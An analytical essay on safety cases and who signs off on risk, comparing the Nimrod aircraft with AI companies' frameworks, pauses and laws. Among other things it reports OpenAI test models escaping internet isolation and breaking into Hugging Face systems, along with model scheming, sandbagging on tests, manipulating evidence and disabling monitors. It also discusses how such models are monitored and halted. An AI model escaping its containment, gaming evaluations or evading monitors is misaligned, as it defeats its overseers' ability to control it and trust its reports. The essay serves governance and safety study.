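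This failure differs from the others described so far. The Nimrod assessment was wrong and people acted on it by continuing to fly, whereas nobody acted on the Yugoslavia estimate, which was accurate. Requiring a signed safety case may have made matters worse, since a signed case is more reassuring than none. The requirement also gave the people writing the safety case a reason to reach the convenient answer, as the pressure for a public case against Iraq did for intelligence analysts.

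Nimrod counts against the ownership explanation only if owning a risk means no more than having the authority to sign for it. The project team's leader had that authority, but he signed without understanding what he was signing, and nobody above him checked whether he understood it. Haddon-Cave's verdict that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft benefits from hindsight, since he knew which hazard to look for. Still, nearly half of the hazards were open, and anyone who had read the reports and asked about them would have learned that the work was unfinished.

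The Ministry responded by creating a Military Aviation Authority (MAA) as regulator and naming duty holders for air safety at several levels, from station or force commanders upwards. Each duty holder is personally and legally responsible for risk to life in a defined area. A commander who cannot reduce a risk far enough has to pass it up to somebody who can. The MAA External Audit Panel reviewed the reforms a few years later and found that duty holders understood the idea of risk to life and appeared to have absorbed it, though more work remained. This finding is about attitudes, and it would take far longer to learn whether fewer aircraft are lost.

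### Who would accept the case for an AI model

An AI safety case would go through the same steps. Buhl and colleagues sketch what each step might contain, using the example of a large model that anyone with a free account can use.

The developer first sets the scope, which covers how it trained the model, who can access it and which safeguards it uses. The scope can include an expiry condition. In the sketch, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for limited extra training. Once the model passes those limits, it needs a new safety case. An expiry condition matters more for AI than for a platform because users and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from a model after its release.

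The sketch then sets the objective by defining unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Ordinary testing could not confirm that the risk is below this threshold. By a standard statistical rule, an observer who has seen no accidents in *n* years can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 30 million accident-free years. The safety case therefore has to rest on reasoning, though the threshold can guide it.

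The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The developer lists the capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and presents evaluations showing that the model lacks them. A reviewer can then ask whether the list is complete and whether the tests would have found a capability if it were there.

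Inability arguments stop holding as models improve, and some already have. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to the outlet's report that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both carry the company's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical." For such a model, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop misuse or that the model will not misuse its own abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established method existed for supporting such arguments. They also warned that a model might behave well in tests in order to pass them, which would make the test results unreliable evidence.

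Under their proposal for companies, one team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and senior management makes the decision. They recommend that developers commit to not releasing future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. A model would then need approval from both the reviewers and senior management. Without that commitment, the reviewers would only be advising, and management could release the model despite their objections.

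A safety case can be reviewed by an internal safety team, which knows the models well but works for the company, or by an outside ethics board, which is more independent but has less time and less experience with the models. Buhl and colleagues think companies can start without outside reviewers but should aim to add them later. They think regulators could eventually do what HSE does offshore, if governments give them the powers, and suggest that new review bodies begin by giving advice.

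Senior managers of an AI company easily pass three of the tests for an owner: everybody knows who they are, they can hold back a model, and they have the money to improve it. It is less clear that they answer to the right people, because investors and customers mostly want the model released, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no relationship with the company. An oil company's managers are in a similar position, which is one reason Parliament did not leave the final decision to them.

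### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that most proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, when the developer shows that it has tested the finished model and found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout design and manufacture and, as Feakins and colleagues write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

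For a model, decisions of this kind would include which texts to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but hides its reasoning. By the time of release, either decision is expensive to reverse. If the gate comes at release, the company has also already spent the money and announced the date, which puts it in a position similar to that of a project team whose aircraft has been flying for 30 years.

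They also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. A reader given only the claim and the results cannot see the assumptions that link them, which are where a reviewer would start.

It is also difficult to decide which dangers a safety case has to cover. One widely cited framework covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that size, and who decides. The person who sets the scope can remove a risk from the safety case without anyone having to accept it.

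In their own account, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. They illustrate this with a training method in which people rate a model's answers. The method makes the model less likely to help with weapons but can also make it flatter its users, which the risk owner may choose to accept. The example is useful because the trade-off is explicit. It also shows the limits of the idea, since the owner is accepting a harm that will fall on users.

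A safeguard can work and still leave many failures. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of other goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the rate fell to 0.5 per cent and the test resembled real use, a million similar tasks would include 5,000 cases of scheming. Most might be trivial, but somebody has to judge that, and they cannot tell from the improvement alone whether 5,000 is acceptable.

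For the very worst outcomes, they suggest that the ALARP standard could help. The severity of a model ending human control of the future looks infinite, and multiplying it by even a tiny probability leaves it infinite. ALARP allows an owner to go ahead once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. This does not seem to solve the problem, because an infinite *L* makes the right-hand side of the formula above infinite too, so no precaution would count as grossly disproportionate, including never building the model. To get an answer, somebody has to put a finite figure on *L*, and that judgement is as much political as technical.

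People who want better AI safety cases disagree most sharply about whether an outside party should also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues relay a proposal for the decision-maker to read both. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a fair point about history, but the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case failed largely because their task was to show that the aircraft was safe. Someone with the opposite task might well have asked about the open hazards.

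Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases are bad for the thinking of the people who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In discussing his argument, Feakins and colleagues accept the danger, which engineers call "paper safety", but reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development. They are right about what a good safety case does, but a company racing its competitors might not produce one. The Nimrod team did not, even though it had no competitors to race.

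### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A risk approval required only before release would therefore not have covered it.

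OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model improves through repeated trial and feedback. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The earlier checks partly address the complaint about timing, although "should be required" is weaker than "is required".

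OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the wider system, which includes both safety cases and safety reviews. A model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and may then be released to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move.

OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage. During research, it relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Research can also involve very large experiments; the company gives the example of 10,000 AI agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and whether monitors could tell if it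 did. For a public release, the company runs more safety tests, re-examines alerts from the period of staff use and has outsiders test its most capable models.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews can hold up work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, and that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. However, this information comes from OpenAI itself, and it does not show how many models were approved on weak evidence.

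The September pause also tests the fourth step, monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help only if someone gives the order promptly, and in September most of the delay came after a person had begun investigating. More importantly, the work now pauses automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. If the control system breaks down, output from the most capable research models also stops.

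It is less clear who signs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so these details may change. According to 日本時事新聞, the November arrangements keep the same bodies, and the advisory group may examine the decision at each stage while the committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, supervises.

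| Gate | Who makes the argument | Who accepts | Must anyone outside agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore installation | The duty holder | The regulator | Yes |
| US federal computer system | The team responsible for the system | One authorising official, by signature | No |
| Nimrod safety case, 2001–05 | BAE Systems and the project team | The project team | No, though QinetiQ advised |
| OpenAI model, under the 2025 framework | Company staff | The company's leadership | No |

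OpenAI's gate most resembles the American government's, except that the decision belongs to a group, "leadership", rather than to one authorising official. If a model caused serious harm after passing a review, members of the leadership could each say they had relied on the advisory group, and the group could say it had only made a recommendation. The Nimrod's adviser, manufacturer and project team were in much the same position. Requiring one executive to sign for each move between stages, with a list of the remaining risks, would take almost no effort and would give the board a specific person to question.

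Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group can object but cannot stop a model from moving to the next stage. Leadership can, and so presumably can the board, which has the power to replace the leadership. Outsiders have a growing role in producing the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They will also publish their findings, but their role is closer to a reviewer's than a regulator's. Unless the law requires otherwise, OpenAI can therefore hear an outside assessor's objection, disagree and move the model to the next stage.

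## Who decides on evaluation results inside AI companies

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releasing a model, and other companies have similar arrangements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta, which owns Facebook, let one or two executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind could not determine who, if anyone, can stop a release that the company's executives want. All four companies have published safety frameworks, so a worrying test result is less likely to get lost there than a customs letter was in Beirut. But each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it when keeping to a threshold would cost it money.

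### Who tests, who recommends and who signs

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts assess the risks of the company's models and write a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release particular models. Afterwards, the chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public-interest mission.

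Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, staff typically test a model before adding its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it one of three risk levels. A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. It is "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing the model would make possible one that no safeguard could prevent.

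The table sets these rules beside OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company has been rewriting.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Staff experts, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Interprets the results | The experts who draft the risk assessment | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
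| Recommends | The drafters, with colleagues' comments attached | The Safety Advisory Group | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | The Chief AI Officer or the director |
| Can overrule | The board and Trust must approve in one special case; otherwise they hear afterwards | Leadership can overrule the advisory group; a board committee supervises | The board has general oversight |
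| Default above a threshold | Extra protections, but no automatic stop | The model waits until its safeguards pass a review | Release waits until safeguards cut the risk to "moderate"; at "critical", development waits too |

Google DeepMind's decision rights are harder to describe. Seven specialist reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executive leadership. They urged the company to make clear who has the authority to decide and to appoint an executive risk officer.

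On the five-level scale, Meta's and OpenAI's rules are gates, because a model above the threshold is held until someone accepts its safeguards. Anthropic's policy also has an approval step, but its thresholds mainly trigger default actions, which are one level lower. Anthropic's board and Trust usually receive findings at the second level, where executives report their decisions and the board and Trust need not reply. Google DeepMind's framework is difficult to place because a gate requires a known decision-maker, and it is unclear who that would be.

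Meta's framework is not quite consistent about who approves a release. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Since the officer supervises the director, the officer would presumably win a disagreement. Meta also plans to send every report of rule-breaking to both officials and to an internal governance team. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives their reports, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member.

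Meta's Chief AI Officer must also give the director enough people, money and computing power to do the job. As at OpenAI, the weak point in the ownership of risk assessments at Anthropic and Meta is the executives' accountability, since even their own boards seldom have to approve their decisions.

### The case for flexible judgement

A panel for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The institute concluded that the leading companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The panel was harsher about Elon Musk's xAI, finding no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

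These grades are expert opinions, and some of the criticism is out of date. The panel wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model, and OpenAI described such a review in November. The panel also wanted OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's findings binding, but leadership could still influence them by choosing its members, who are senior OpenAI staff.

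The companies argue that they cannot write precise rules for a technology they do not yet know how to measure. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will be enough. It has also found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Meta calls evaluation "a nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model.

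Anthropic's experience with its first policy gives this argument some support. The policy required evaluations every three months, and the company found that this schedule made teams test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason is plausible, since rushed tests can easily miss what a model can do, but it also doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline it had set for itself.

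The argument for flexibility is much stronger for the choice of tests than for the choice of who decides. British offshore operators may argue for a platform's safety in whatever way suits it, but they all know that the Health and Safety Executive will accept or refuse the case. An AI company could likewise leave its choice of tests open while setting rules for who signs off, who can veto, and what happens if nobody signs off, because those rules don't depend on the science of evaluation.

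Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

### One judgement, from test to release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and do beneficial work in those fields. Before the release, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

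The lower threshold covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. The higher one, which Anthropic calls CB-2, covers new kinds. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to enable that team to do everything that normally requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

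Anthropic had already made two similar judgements that autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, placed that model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

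Comparing each model with the last is sensible while progress is gradual, but it works less well if one model suddenly overcomes several weaknesses at once. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but for a different danger. It examined whether the model could automate AI research and thought it unlikely that the model could do so fully. Its agreement with Anthropic covered only that subject. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

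Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the release. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also have the final say on risk assessments, so either could presumably have reversed the biological judgement. The board presumably could have too, through its general authority over the chief executive, although the policy did not require it to approve this release. The Trust can demand an outside review, but only of a Risk Report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and their conclusions do not bind the company. The American government could also have intervened, as it had in June when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

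If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its existing kind of protection to a wider range of biological uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and give governments policy advice. The company had already put expanded biological safeguards on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so declaring that the new model had crossed the threshold might have made little difference to Fable 5.2. The declaration could have mattered more for Mythos, which approved organisations use with fewer safeguards.

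The low stakes probably made an honest judgement easier, since the executives had less to lose by admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. They also mean the threshold offers less protection than its description suggests. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models this dangerous well enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing them, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

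The threshold was less than six months old. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, applied the threshold to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. In May the company required instead that a model be able to functionally replace rare experts, which is harder to achieve, but it also lowered the damage required to a level comparable with Covid-19. Because these changes work in opposite directions, it is hard to tell whether Mythos 5.2 would have been judged differently under the old wording.

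### When a threshold binds the company that wrote it

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

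Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on with weak precautions, the others will set the pace and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

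Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning models past the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all rivals with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

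Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the case that worries Anthropic most. The company also expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

The collective-action argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 3.0 per cent. To cancel that benefit, each of the other three would have to raise its risk by a third, to about 1.33 per cent.

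Now suppose the developer that stops was the careful one, with a risk of only 0.25 per cent. The benefit of its stopping would be cancelled if the risk from each of the others rose from 1 to only about 1.08 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument works best for a company that really is much safer than its rivals. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, because the company making the argument also judges how safe it is.

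Version 3.0 partly addresses this by requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk others are already creating. This special case in the table above is the policy's strongest internal check. A later revision, in April, let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The policy has also loosened in smaller ways. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report. The Nimrod case suggests that this separation is worth keeping, but version 3.4 requires only internal feedback.

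The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change to its pause pledge. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The old pledge was also useful inside Anthropic, which credits earlier versions of its policy with forcing staff to finish difficult safety work. The company hopes that published safety goals will now do the same, but describes them as "not hard commitments". A team has a stronger claim on people and money when a release can't go ahead without its work than when it only has a public goal to meet.

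Amodei wants the law to impose the limit that Anthropic no longer accepts alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His proposal fits the collective-action argument, since a law would bind his competitors too, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic should do until such a law exists.

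Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how difficult it is for a company to keep to a fixed threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 then defined the threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it in July.

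Under the July definition, a model could cross the threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year, as much as two ordinary years would bring.

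The July revision also excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI tools kept it at the usual rate, AI would have doubled the speed of research. The threshold still would not be met, because overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't indicate that. This reason is coherent, but the new wording also makes the threshold apply later.

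In a share-offering document of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted by Zinner, 2026, in the newsletter *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a trend and the second a single model. Mowshowitz was more critical, and titled his discussion of the card's section on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

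The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic redefines thresholds only to avoid crossing them. But it also committed Anthropic to less than it would have under a promise to pause, because stopping is not among the policy's main consequences. Those are ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, tests of the model's alignment (how reliably its behaviour matches what people intend) and outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. The declaration could matter for the two conditional promises to delay, but only if Anthropic also knew enough about its competitors.

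### Two decisions to stop

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most capable models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got limited access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

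People at OpenAI appear to have decided on the September pause after an incident, since the company introduced automatic pauses only later. The automatic pauses also cover only the affected job, whereas the September pause was much wider. After the next breach, someone at OpenAI would probably still have to decide whether to stop all frontier training.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model although no incident had occurred. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100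 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects. This makes the delay more credible, because a company that was merely waiting would have had no reason to move them.

The policy probably influenced the decision. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had met the threshold for automated research, and the policy's recommendations at that threshold include much stronger security and evidence of alignment. But Amodei's explanation mentions neither of the two promises to delay. Since April the policy has also explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit. That clause doesn't require a delay, so the decision is best described as executive discretion.

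Discretion has an advantage over triggers because a trigger can respond only to what its designers chose to measure, whereas Amodei could act on a general judgement that his company was not ready. The White House team that planned for the invasion of Ukraine also existed because senior people wanted it, without any rule requiring it.

The disadvantage is that the person who ordered the delay can end it. Amodei's passage gives a month for restarting but no test that the company must pass first. If security is still inadequate in January, he will have to delay again, even though rivals, by his own account, are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. He considers six weeks "very substantial" for that reason, and it will also make another six-week delay harder to justify to colleagues.

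Commercial pressure did not prevent this delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, so the company may have been concerned about its reputation as well as its security.

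Some of Anthropic's other steps look more like rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He says it will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more powerful ones. A fixed wait gives people time to object without first having to persuade an executive to stop. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, so for now the steps depend on his public commitment.

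A short written rule for both companies could name who may order a pause, give at least one person outside the chain of command the power to extend it, and list the conditions for resuming work. The rule need not remove anyone's discretion to stop earlier.

### Decisions to keep out of the hands of AI agents

So far, people have made all of these decisions, but they increasingly rely on work done by AI agents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind such assessments, and warns that they might also be able to manipulate the evidence. According to Meta, a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or disables the systems monitoring it, could lead to a loss of control.

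AI agents can usefully run tests, search for errors and draft arguments, but letting one give the final approval is risky. An agent cannot fully own a decision, because a court or a board cannot hold it to account as it can an executive. An agent built on the model under review, or on a closely related one, may also share that model's faults. Companies should therefore reserve at least the final go/no-go decisions for a named person.

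- Starting or resuming the training of a more capable model. Anthropic's policy already lists, as a sabotage risk, an AI system that manipulates how its successors are trained.
- Giving a model wider access inside the company, for instance to source code, the internet or the files that contain the model itself. OpenAI treats the move from research to staff use as a separate stage because it adds so much risk.
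- Releasing a model to the public, or loosening its safeguards for selected customers. The people who might suffer need somebody to question afterwards.
- Ruling that a model is below a threshold, or changing the threshold or the test. Any of these can remove a risk from the decision before anyone has to accept it.
- Overriding an alarm, switching off a monitor or restarting work after a stop.

Companies can give agents much more freedom to stop work than to start it, as OpenAI already does with its automatic pauses. If an agent halts a training run by mistake, the company loses some time and money, but a person can check the run and restart it, whereas the harm from wrongly letting a run continue may be impossible to undo. This freedom has a limit, because staff who lose a day's work to false alarms every week will look for ways around the system.

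A person can sign the form without really making the decision. The Nimrod project leader signed a safety case he did not understand, and an executive could as easily sign a 200-page assessment that AI agents wrote and other agents checked. Before signing, the executive should have to explain in their own words the best argument against going ahead and why it fails. A few staff who did not build the model should repeat a sample of the tests from the raw results rather than rely on an agent's summary. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss when it reviews an assessment of itself, but its review should not count as an independent check.

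## What governments and outside evaluators can do with AI findings

An AI company can't review itself independently, so someone outside the company has to. Several governments and nonprofit evaluators now receive findings about the most capable models, but few of them have to respond, and fewer can stop a model. The United States government forced two models off the market in June 2026, but it used export rules that contain no procedure for weighing an AI evaluation.

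### What three laws require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives regulators the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

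The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, a report explaining why they consider each model's residual risk acceptable. They do not need the AI Office to accept the report before they release a model, whereas operators of British oil platforms do need their regulator's acceptance. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

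These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also request a model's withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses.

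Under the EU AI Act, an evaluation finding can lead to an enforceable demand, but the European Commission decides whether to use its powers. Even if a panel of independent scientists sends it a formal alert about a model, the Commission may do nothing. The Act also exempts much of the research done before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model.

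California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so revisions like Anthropic's are still legal.

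New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban. Neither state's law now lets officials block a model because it is dangerous.

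The penalties also differ. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat offence.

All three laws put most of the duties on the company that sends the finding. British ministers must respond to their climate advisers, but no official in Brussels, California or New York has to tell a developer or the public what they concluded from a particular report.

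### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore wrote in a parliamentary answer of 3 December that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and neither institute can order a developer to delay a release.

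In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, a second Commons committee opened an inquiry that covers companies' safety testing and incident reporting (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

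Taking part in a test also gives a government only limited control over it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computers, data and model access it needs. They examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. A government in that position can contribute to a finding without being able to check it. Even AISI and CAISI depend on developers for access to models before release.

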